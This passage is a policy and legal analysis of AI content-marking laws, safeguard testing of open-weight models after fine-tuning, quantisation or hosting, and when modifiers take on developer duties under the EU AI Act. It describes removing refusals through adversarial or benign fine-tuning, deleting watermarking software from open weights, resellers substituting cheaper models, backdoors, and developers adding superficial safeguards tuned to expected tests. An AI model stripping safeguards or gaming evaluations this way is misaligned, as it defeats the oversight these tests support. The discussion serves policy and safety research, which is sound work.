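A developer that uses Apache 2.0 can therefore send a notice without claiming a power its licence doesn't give it. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the state, which can enforce it. The process can take a week from the developer's discovery to the licensee's deadline. It may never start, because the law expressly does not require developers to monitor their licensees, and anonymous downloaders can't be identified.

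The termination option leaves a gap, because the duty to fix the system or stop using it applies to licensees that receive a notice. If the developer terminates the licence instead, this part of the act doesn't require the licensee to stop using the system, and nobody has to tell the Attorney General. The state would have to rely on whatever marking duty the licensee has as a producer of its own system.

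| Actor | Before SB 1000 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Marks content if its system has more than a million monthly users; must offer a visible mark | Marks content whatever the number of users; hidden mark only |
| Developer that licenses its system | Requires marking by contract; revokes the licence within 96 hours of learning of a breach | Explains the licensee's duties; terminates or sends a notice within 72 hours |
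| Licensee | Stops using the system after revocation | Fixes the system or stops, and reports within 96 hours of a notice |
| Download site, from January 2027 | May not knowingly offer a system that does not place the required marks | Same wording, but the marking duty now covers many more systems |
| Large platform, from January 2027 | Detects marks, lets users inspect them, does not knowingly strip them | Similar duties, with changes from a separate law |

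Removing the million-user threshold is the change that affects the most people. The act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, including hobbyists and small firms. A volunteer who fine-tuned an image model and posted it for download would probably have the same marking duty as a large company. A violation lasting 30 days could cost $150,000. But SB 1000 makes one duty easier for small developers by letting them direct users to a compatible detection tool that someone else runs.

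Open-weight developers also have to work out what the act means by a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The phrase describes the mark in the picture, so a developer could argue that it complies by including separate software that adds a durable watermark by default, even though anyone with the weights can delete or disable that software before making any pictures. The rules about licensees support this reading, since they would have little purpose if developers had to make marking impossible to disable. The act also requires marks only "to the extent it is technically feasible".

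SB 1000 dropped the visible mark because, according to the bill's author, visible labels can imply that everything without one is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are the easiest for consumers to use. The objection is reasonable, because a hidden mark helps ordinary viewers only if someone shows them what it contains. That now depends mostly on the large platforms, and smaller sites have no duty to show viewers this information.

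A second law signed the same day, AB 2713, revised the platforms' duties. It requires platforms to look for marks "associated with" a file as well as those inside it, but lets them ignore any mark that doesn't work with a widely adopted standard (text also from CalMatters, 2026). SB 1000 requires developers to use marks that work with recognised industry standards, so they can no longer rely on a private format that no platform reads. The platforms' duties still apply only to marks that exist, so a fake picture from a model with its marking software removed can pass through without a label.

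### What "knowingly" asks of a download site

SB 1000 left the rule for download sites unchanged, and the act does not define "knowingly". A site clearly knows about a problem if its staff have read a model page that advertises the removal of the watermark, and it probably knows if they have read a researcher's report with convincing test results. A site that has never examined a file doesn't know about the problem in the ordinary sense, though a court might disagree if the site had deliberately avoided finding out.

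The act does not say whether a download site must check its models. It excuses developers from monitoring their licensees but has no equivalent clause for download sites. Although one could infer from this omission that the legislature expected sites to check, the word "knowingly" more naturally suggests that it didn't. On that reading, a site that tests its models exposes itself to penalties that it could avoid by not testing. Rane's point that developers have little incentive to foresee harm applies equally to these sites.

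Deciding what to test is harder than testing so many files. If an automatic test took a minute for each of the 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories that Xu and colleagues counted, 100 machines could finish in about 15 days, and many models produce only text and need no test. But the same image weights may produce marked pictures in one program and unmarked pictures in another. A site that offers weights without software can't determine whether the "system" places marks, unless the developer trained them into the weights.

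The size of the risk is also unclear, because the penalty is $5,000 per violation but the act doesn't specify whether a site commits one violation per model or one per download. The rule that counts each day as a separate violation covers developers, large platforms and camera makers, but not download sites. If each model counts once, a site that knowingly kept 1,000 unmarked image models would owe $5 million. Because of this uncertainty, a cautious site might block whole categories of models in California.

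A clearer rule could require steps that the site controls. The site could ask uploaders whether a model generates pictures, video or audio and what adds the mark, then display the answers. The law could also set a deadline for acting on a credible report, as it does for developers. Any site could comply without testing every file, although uploaders could still lie and the rule would not affect distributors beyond the law's reach.

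### How the EU and China divide the work

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act splits the duties between providers, who must make AI content detectable by software, and deployers, who must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated text, as Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice published that June calls for providers to combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The combination makes sense because metadata can carry detailed information and a watermark is more likely to survive editing.

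Making deployers responsible for the visible label matches duties to control more closely than either version of California's act does. An image model's provider can't know whether a picture of a politician will appear in a satire or a news report, but the organisation that publishes it does. Article 50 places no duty on download sites or social platforms as such. It applies to open-source systems, but GitHub says the code accepts documentation that tells downstream users about good marking practice. California moved towards this approach when it replaced mandatory revocation with notices.

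China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more actors. Companies that offer AI services must put a hidden label in the metadata and add a visible one where the content could mislead people. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling materials. People who post AI content must declare it, and no one may maliciously remove labels or supply tools for doing so. A service may omit the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the content, but the service must keep a record for at least six months.

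Chinese platforms must also warn viewers that content may be AI-generated if they find no hidden label and the user has declared nothing, but they detect other signs of AI. This rule can catch pictures from a downloaded model whose marking software someone has deleted, which California's rules for platforms cannot. But a platform can also mistakenly label a real photograph as suspected AI.

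## Testing safeguards before and after a model changes hands

An output mark identifies AI-made content, while refusals, filters and other safeguards are meant to stop a model from producing something harmful. Testing those safeguards provides little evidence about versions of the model that the tester never saw. In the invented chain, the developer's results may no longer hold once the start-up fine-tunes the model, the cloud company adds filters, or the retailer connects the assistant to its order system.

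### What a safeguard test examines

A tester can examine the weights alone, the weights with filters around them, or the finished product. Suppose a shopper asks the assistant which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. Testing the weights alone shows whether the model handles the question safely. Testing them with the cloud company's filters shows whether the filters catch a dangerous answer. Only a test of the finished product shows whether the start-up's instruction to recommend products leads the assistant to suggest buying the cleaners that make the gas.

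A good test result for the product can also hide a weakness in the weights. If a filter blocks every dangerous answer, the assistant passes, but someone who runs the same weights without the filter can still get those answers.

| Object of the test | Who can test it | Access | Computing power and expertise | Possible legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Developer; after an open release, anyone with a copy | The weight file | One graphics processor (GPU) for simple tests of the 8-billion-weight model; far more computing and specialist knowledge to simulate a skilled attacker | Content that is illegal to generate |
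| Weights with filters | The company that runs them | Filter settings and logs | Little beyond what the service already uses; people who understand the filters | The same, plus privacy rules if the tests use real customers' requests |
| Finished product | Start-up; retailer, as a customer would see it | Instructions, connected systems, test accounts | Little computing; knowledge of the goods and the shoppers | The same, plus contract terms that restrict testing |

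The developer can't run the retailer's test, because it has neither the start-up's instructions nor access to the order system. The retailer can find a dangerous answer but usually can't tell whether the weights, a filter or an instruction caused it.

### Why developers have to test altered versions

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that testing an open-weight model's inputs and outputs isn't enough, because others can remove the model's refusals after release. The institute, a government research body, wants developers to measure what such a model can do after adversarial fine-tuning, which means retraining it as an attacker might.

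Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that most reports on leading open-weight models leave out tests of altered versions. As of March 2026, they knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They also warn that without common tests, developers might be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well only on the tests they expect.

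Alterations made with no harmful intent can also weaken safety. Casper and colleagues include quantisation and the merging of two models in their list of changes that can do this. The developer in the invented chain could repeat the refusal tests on a 4-bit version with very little work, whereas simulating a determined attacker would take much more.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI simulated such an attacker before it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker had technical skill and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of the model that almost never refused requests, and gave others extra training to make them as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI kept all these versions private.

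The team compared the altered models with three open-weight competitors (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in experimental procedures and attack planning. The hacking tests used competition puzzles and simulated computer networks.

On a biology test with long written answers, the model that OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human experts. A developer that tested only the published version would have missed this capability.

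The altered gpt-oss model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level in biology or hacking either, and the company released it.

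Wallace and colleagues also argued that gpt-oss added little to the danger from open-weight models already available. They did not retrain the competing models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. As a general rule for releases, though, this comparison could miss a large cumulative increase. If ten developers in turn each published a model 4 points more capable than the last, each release would look like a small step, but the total increase would be 40 points. A fixed danger threshold avoids this problem, but outsiders can't check it unless the developer discloses it.

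METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into that difficulty when it reviewed OpenAI's method. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out all of these except its request for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. It also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review therefore supports OpenAI's method more than its decision to release the weights.

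Testing an altered model can also show whether an earlier safeguard worked. OpenAI roughly halved the biology text from several sources in gpt-oss's training data, but found no clear effect when it compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Removing harmful text worked better in experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and its research partners, where it protected models against adversarial fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on how a developer filters the data. Only the developer can filter the original training data, and it can't safely assume that the filtering worked.

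OpenAI's competitors did not have to do similar work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. If testing stays voluntary, a careful developer pays for tests that delay its release, and less careful competitors publish first. That is a good reason to make the test a legal duty for developers of the most capable open-weight models, since they control the release. The duty would be excessive for the invented 8-billion-weight model if much more capable models were already public and its training data gave it no unusual expertise.

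OpenAI's test also didn't cover a case METR describes, in which a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Someone else could build on that work with far less money than the attacker OpenAI imagined. OpenAI can't test the start-up's model before it exists, so the start-up would have to test it.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and the start-up's re-test

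A business can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely reduced a language model's safety. Checking the examples for offensive or dangerous content doesn't prevent this, because they contain none. One plausible explanation is that the examples reward the model for being helpful and seldom show it refusing.

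Recent experiments have found the same problem in other kinds of model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned three audio models on four harmless datasets. Fewer than 10% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded before fine-tuning, but in the worst case 87.12% succeeded afterwards. The researchers chose harmless recordings that were close to harmful material, so the higher figure shows how bad the damage can get rather than what a typical business should expect.

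If the start-up measures only how well its assistant answers customers, it might not notice such a change and could approve a version that has lost many of its refusals. *SPQR* (2025) fine-tuned image models on harmless pictures and found that the models often followed instructions as well as before, or better, while harmful behaviour returned.

None of these results gives a failure rate for an 8-billion-weight model trained on customer-service conversations. They do justify a re-test, which the start-up could do in three steps:

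1. Send the same 600 harmful requests to the original model and the fine-tuned one, without filters or special instructions, and count the unsafe answers from each.
2. Put about 200 questions to the finished assistant about dangers specific to the retailer, such as mixing cleaning products, using a heater indoors or revealing another customer's address.
3. Have a person read every answer that a grading program marks as unsafe or uncertain, and a random sample of the rest.

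Testing the original model too lets the start-up separate the effects of its fine-tuning from weaknesses that were already there. Suppose the original gives unsafe answers to 2% of requests and the fine-tuned model to 5%. With 100 requests, the start-up would expect 2 unsafe answers from the original and 5 from the fine-tuned model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 600, it would expect 12 and 30, and a standard statistical test would detect a difference of that size about four times in five. If the fine-tuned model gave no unsafe answers to the 600 requests, the start-up could be 95% confident that the true rate for requests of that kind was below 0.5%.

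The comparison would produce 1,200 answers, which a model this small can generate with little computing. Reading them all at a minute each would take 20 hours, so a company with paying customers could afford the work even without a grading program. The developer could lower the cost further by publishing its test requests and its own results, which the EU doesn't require it to give to companies building on its model.

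If the re-test shows that the model refuses fewer harmful requests, the start-up can add examples of suitable refusals to its training data and fine-tune again. It should repeat the whole re-test after each round of fine-tuning, but only the 200 product questions after a change to the assistant's instructions. A filter might also catch the unsafe answers, but the start-up should then test the finished product with the filter on and avoid distributing the weights without it.

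The start-up doesn't need to repeat OpenAI's biology work. Customer-service conversations are unlikely to teach a model how to make a pathogen, and an attacker could start from the developer's original weights anyway. If the start-up trained the model on laboratory procedures or methods of breaking into computers, it would need specialists to test for new dangerous abilities, especially before publishing the weights. (Whether the law would then give it a developer's duties is a separate question.)

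The retailer should run its own tests on the assistant before launch. The retailer knows, for example, that customers confuse two products with similar labels, but the start-up may not know this. The retailer also decides which systems the assistant can reach, so it should check that a shopper can't talk the assistant into giving an unauthorised refund.

### What a host can check

The developer's test results may not hold for a hosted copy either, because a model can behave differently from one host to another. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that a host may send requests to a related model under the original name. Moonshot began checking other companies' services after users complained about poor results from its Kimi models. It traced many complaints to wrong settings for how the model chooses its next word, but then found that differences between its own service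 and others were "widespread".

Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the model's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. It measures whether the model calls a tool in the same situations and whether the calls are correctly formatted. In the results from 15 November 2025 in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service and 1,703 on Fireworks, about 13% fewer. All of these calls were correctly formatted, so a test of format alone would have missed the gap. The model made 1,984 calls on Moonshot's own faster service, so some variation is normal.

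The later version of the verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, has six checks, which cover settings, reading text in pictures, other visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The mathematics check can reveal damage from quantisation that shorter tests miss. Running all six took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $720, a modest amount for a company that sells access to many customers.

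But none of the six tests measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A host could pass them all even if its settings or number format weakened the refusals. The cloud company should send the same set of harmful requests to a reference copy with the developer's recommended settings, to the version it serves with its filters off, and to that version with its filters on. Comparing the first two would show what its own changes did to the model, and comparing the last two would show what the filters add. It could run these tests once and share the results with every business that uses the service.

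Outsiders have to infer such changes from the model's answers. Gao and colleagues' "model equality testing" collects many answers from a service and from a reference copy and measures how much the two sets differ. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), the test can also allow for reference copies in two different number formats, so that a legitimate choice between them doesn't count as a substitution.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses one answer from the service for each ordinary prompt. For example, an auditor could generate 99 answers on a trusted copy of the model, score them together with the service's answer, and see where that answer ranks among the 100. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank. If its answers to many prompts keep ranking near the bottom, something differs from the trusted copy. A dishonest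 host would find this audit hard to detect because the prompts look like normal use.

A detected difference may be trivial. The researchers tested three small open-weight models on several companies' services. Gao and colleagues' measure flagged one combination of model and service every time, while the other methods rarely did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. A customer who gets a positive result should ask the host for its settings before accusing it of swapping the model.

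Sometimes substitution is a more likely explanation. *KBF* (2026) audited 11 relay platforms, which resell access to other companies' models. Of the 42 combinations of platform and model it checked, 12 were inconsistent with the model named. Ten of those involved Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive closed models in the audit, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash passed on every platform where they were checked. The pattern suggests some resellers saved money by supplying a cheaper model. If so, the developer's safety tests of the named model would not apply to the one the customer was using.

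### What a repository can check

Repositories already scan uploads for malicious code. Some AI models are stored in pickle, an older Python file format that can contain commands as well as data. A computer may run those commands when someone loads the model, which could let an attacker steal passwords. Hugging Face scans files for known malware and lists suspicious commands in pickle files. Many developers now use safetensors, a format designed to hold only a model's numbers and a description of them, which removes this route of attack.

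A scanner can do this by reading the file, without running the model. But reading the file can't show whether the model will explain how to make a weapon. To find that out, the repository would have to load the model, send it requests and judge the answers. Even then it could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger.

Casper and colleagues say that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their content rules. One reason is the number of models. Running simple refusal tests on the 2.1 million repositories that Xu and colleagues counted would be expensive but possible. Adversarially fine-tuning each one is not practical, since even at $1,000 per model it would cost over $2 billion.

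The results would also be hard to interpret. Models differ in design and need different prompt templates, and many produce no text at all. Some developers publish models for research before training them to refuse anything, so a low refusal score doesn't show that such a model breaks the site's rules. A model with a high score could still become unsafe after somebody alters it.

A repository could reasonably scan every file for malicious code and reserve behavioural tests for popular models and those that users report. Refusal tests of the 500 most-downloaded models would take only about 83 GPU-hours if each took ten minutes on one GPU. The repository could also display the uploader's test results next to the exact file they describe, and say clearly when there are none.

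### Tests that may be illegal

Developers cannot lawfully run some tests even when they have the access and skill, and the clearest case is testing for sexual images of children. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such images with AI. To find out whether a new model can produce them, a tester might have to create one, which is a crime in Britain. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that this liability stopped developers from testing their models, so authorities could only remove images after someone had made them.

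A developer can still run some indirect checks. It can search its training data for known illegal images with the help of organisations allowed to handle them. It can also send a written request to a filter alone, without passing it to the image model, to see whether the filter blocks it. Neither check shows what the weights would produce if someone removed the filter.

The UK has created a possible solution but has not fully put it into effect. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence could cover tests of ordinary models as well as models built for abuse, and could extend to other illegal material, including extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults. The minister could charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation and withdraw it.

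The section authorises no one until both Houses of Parliament approve regulations, as the Act's general provisions require, and the minister then authorises each tester. No regulations appear to have followed by early December 2026, so a British developer should not assume that it may run these tests. A UK defence also would not protect a tester from prosecution under another country's law.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. It will not apply to an online service that unknowingly stores such a tool for a user and promptly removes it on finding out, and this exemption would probably cover a repository. A repository can act on a model's description or a user's report, but running the model to confirm a suspicion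 could be a crime unless the repository is an authorised tester.

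## When a modifier takes on the developer's duties

A start-up that fine-tunes a model should re-test it, but lawmakers must also decide whether the start-up takes on all of a developer's duties. If every modifier counted as a new developer, the volunteer who shrank the hypothetical model to 4 bits would need a technical file, a copyright policy and a training summary. Xu and colleagues found more than a million links between parent and derived models on Hugging Face, and few of the people behind those derived models could produce these documents.

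If modifiers never counted as providers, nobody would be answerable for some models. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes a hypothetical organisation that takes one of the most powerful models and trains it on hate speech. The original developer didn't do this training and may not know about it. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply, because the resulting chatbot is not on the high-risk list. Unless the organisation becomes a provider, nobody has to assess the new model's dangers.

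In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) expect that rules for original developers will be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. One option they give is to have the original developer restrict what others may change. This works only on a hosted service, so open-weight models depend more on a good rule for modifiers.

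Lawmakers and researchers have proposed four kinds of test for when a modifier takes on a developer's duties:

| Test | Who can apply it | When | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | The modifier, if it can find or estimate the original figure | Before training starts | Small changes with large effects, and changes that need no training |
| Money spent | The modifier | Before training starts | The same changes, and more of them as computing gets cheaper |
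| Change in behaviour | Anyone who can run both versions | After the change | Whatever the tests leave out |
| Change of purpose or brand | Whoever chooses the purpose or name | Before launch | New dangers in a model that keeps its purpose and name |

### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original as a practical sign of such a change. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces providers' duties and will follow its own guidelines.

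The invented model took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, by the earlier estimate of six operations per weight per token. The start-up can use the same estimate to work out where it stands:

One-third line: 2.4 × 10²³ operations

Fine-tuning on 5 million tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 5 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

The start-up's fine-tuning uses a millionth of the compute needed to reach the line. It would take about eight minutes on an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed, an assumption the Commission uses in one of its examples. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about 40 cents. To reach the line, the start-up would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, using about 135,000 GPU-hours at a cost of about $400,000. But the 40-cent fine-tuning can change how safely the model behaves, since 100 harmless examples were enough to do so in the experiments described earlier.

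Many modifiers may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, because the EU doesn't require developers to tell companies that build on it. If the start-up can't estimate that figure either, it must use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, the level at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. This would lower its threshold to about 3.3 × 10²² operations, or roughly 700 billion tokens. For models posing systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵. A developer's secrecy can therefore make modifiers become providers after using less compute, though this start-up would still be far below the threshold.

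A modifier that takes on the developer's duties owes them only for its own change. It must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it normally needs a representative there. A modifier of a model that poses systemic risk has a much heavier burden, because it must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties that apply to such models.

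The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional, but Cursor's Composer 2 shows that it can happen. Cursor estimates that its training used about three times as much computing power as the Kimi base model's, which is about nine times the one-third threshold. Cursor would still not have these duties if Composer 2 were too specialised to count as general-purpose. According to Hacker and Holweg, an earlier Commission document treated models that can only write code as too narrow. They object that hospitals, banks and power grids run on code. The final guidelines give many examples of narrow models, such as those that play chess or forecast the weather, but none that writes code.

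It is sometimes unclear who modified a model, as when a customer pays to fine-tune it on the developer's service without receiving the weights. The European Commission suggests in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor. On that view, the developer might count as the modifier even though the customer chose the training examples. But this test doesn't account for who controls the examples, and only the customer can say where they came from.

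### Why use computing power?

The European Commission calls computing power an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but uses it because it combines the number of weights and the amount of training data in one figure that companies can estimate fairly easily. Setting the threshold as a fraction also treats large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same examples takes more computing. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to involve a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright. It also thinks the original developer of a systemic-risk model couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect that risk.

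The best argument for the rule is that a company can calculate whether it applies before spending anything, without a laboratory or a lawyer's opinion on what "significant" means. The estimate can be off by up to 30%. The European Commission admits that few modifications met the criterion in 2025, and presents it as a rule for a future in which modifiers use more computing.

A weakness is that the same fraction triggers two different burdens. For a model with systemic risk, a high threshold protects small firms from safety work they could not afford. For an ordinary model, a modifier that crosses the threshold mostly has to describe the change and its data, which the start-up could do in a day. The Commission could lower the threshold for ordinary models without overburdening anyone. California's training-data law already covers fine-tuning that materially changes what a system does.

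The line also leaves a strange gap for changes that fall below it. If the original developer had fine-tuned the model on the same 5 million tokens, the European Commission would treat the result as the same model, whose documentation the developer must normally keep up to date. When the start-up does it, neither company has to record the change under these rules. The start-up still has duties as the provider of an AI system, such as telling shoppers that they are talking to a machine. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, suggests handling the uncertainty by contract, for example by limiting what a customer may change or requiring the customer to repay any fine its breach causes. Orrick warns that an open-source developer could lose its exemptions by using such terms, because the exemptions depend on letting anyone modify and share the model.

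Modest changes can also push a model's total training compute past 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes that level, even though the modifier used only 22% of the original amount. Hacker and Holweg report that the Commission's consultation document would have made such a modifier a provider, and they praise the idea because it would stop companies from splitting up the work to avoid the rules. The final guidelines have no such rule for modifiers.

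### California's price tag

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have set a similar threshold based on both compute and cost, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

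Unlike the EU's threshold, this one was fixed at 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That equalled 30% of the computing used to train the smallest covered model, but only 3% of that used for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. The $10 million cost condition was meant to spare small firms, but it would have changed little at first, because 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $50 million at the prices assumed above. Computing prices would have had to fall to a fifth of that level before the condition made a difference. The modifier would have assessed its own costs from average cloud prices at the start of fine-tuning, and an outsider could hardly have checked them without the modifier's records.

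SB 1047 was more useful in how it treated modifications below the threshold for treating the modifier as a developer. It created the category of "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Before release, the original developer had to assess the danger from derivatives and take reasonable care to prevent it. The developer therefore remained responsible for some changes that others made, whereas the EU's guidelines do not extend such responsibility to small modifications. But the bill was poorly drafted. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded nearly all fine-tuned copies. The developer's tests still had to consider the risks of later modification.

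The approach was reasonable for very large dangers, because a developer can simulate an attacker before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It would be unreasonable for ordinary faults, because no developer can test for every bad set of customer-service conversations that a stranger might train the model on.

### A new purpose or a new name

For high-risk AI, the EU uses tests that have nothing to do with computing power. Article 25(1) of the AI Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

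1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The change of purpose is the most likely to impose a developer's duties on a business that has never trained a model. If the retailer used its shopping assistant to rank job applicants, it would become a high-risk provider without changing any of the model's weights. The retailer can recognise this before it starts, because it chooses the purpose. It would then have to assess a system whose training it cannot see, the problem Cobbe and colleagues found in the Act's 2023 draft.

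Commentators disagree about how small a use can make a company a provider. Hacker and Holweg think a company becomes one as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates, even if staff check the result. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) is more cautious about staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise or compare CVs. It argues that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. This caution seems right for summaries, but a comparison that decides who gets an interview is hard to distinguish from a ranking. AI agents make the problem worse because they may take on high-risk tasks that no one assigned to them.

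Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider assesses whether it complies with the Act. A later change is a "substantial modification" if that assessment didn't anticipate it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. CERRE gives the example of a retailer's tool for screening applicants to entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge staff for promotion, and adds attendance records and video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Lowering the shortlist cut-off through settings the seller provides is harder to classify, although it may also change who gets hired.

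The original provider therefore partly decides who bears the burden of assessment. If it plans for many changes in its first assessment, its customers won't need new assessments when they make those changes. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to compare changes with. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems don't apply until December 2027.

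Even a good comparison can miss a danger if it covers one system at a time. CERRE describes a hospital where one company's AI estimates the risk of surgery and another's uses that estimate to decide when to alert the ward. The first company recalibrates its system as planned, so the change isn't substantial. But the alerts may get worse, even though nobody has changed the second system. The hospital is best placed to notice, because it runs both.

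A change of name is the easiest of these triggers to observe. Hacker and Holweg would extend it to general-purpose models, so that a firm offering "PromptCompany-GPT" to its staff would take on the developer's duties. They argue that the firm lends the model its reputation, and say it could avoid the duties by choosing a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT". That makes the rule easy to follow, but it also shows that the rule has little to do with safety, since putting its name on a model gives a company no new power to test or repair it. The rule is better suited to deciding whom a customer should contact.

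### Measuring the change in behaviour

The most direct test of whether a modified model counts as new is to compare it with the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and two co-authors, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, develops methods for this. One method scores both models on several broad abilities and adds up the absolute differences to get the distance between them. If the original scores 4, 3, 3 and 2 on four abilities and the modified model scores 4, 3, 2 and 4, the distance is 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

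The other method compares answers to the same multiple-choice questions. It measures how far the models agree, then corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the observed agreement is 0.8 and the expected agreement is 0.5, the similarity is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Two unrelated models would score about 0, and two that always chose the same answers with complete confidence would score 1. This method is better at finding narrow changes, but its results depend heavily on the questions.

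Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare abilities, because general-purpose models are defined by the range of things they can do. This is the wrong choice for safety, because if the start-up's model has lost many of its refusals but knows as much as before, its ability scores may not change. They acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leave that for later work. The 600 harmful requests suggested earlier for the start-up's re-test would measure the loss of refusals directly.

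No one has settled how much a modifier must change a model before taking on the developer's duties. The study leaves that threshold to policymakers. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. That drop looks serious, but the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification sets no numerical threshold, so a lawyer would still have to decide whether the definition applied.

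A test of behaviour also comes late, because the start-up would learn whether it was a provider only after training the model. A bad result would bring it more duties, so it would have a reason to choose easy tests or none. To avoid the delay, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that researchers alter many models by known amounts, measure how their behaviour changes, and look for an easily calculated figure that predicts the change. For quantisation, they would store several models with 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and compare their abilities. A regulator could then set a threshold in bits per weight, which the volunteer would know before starting. A threshold based on computing power wouldn't work here, because ordinary quantisation involves no further training.

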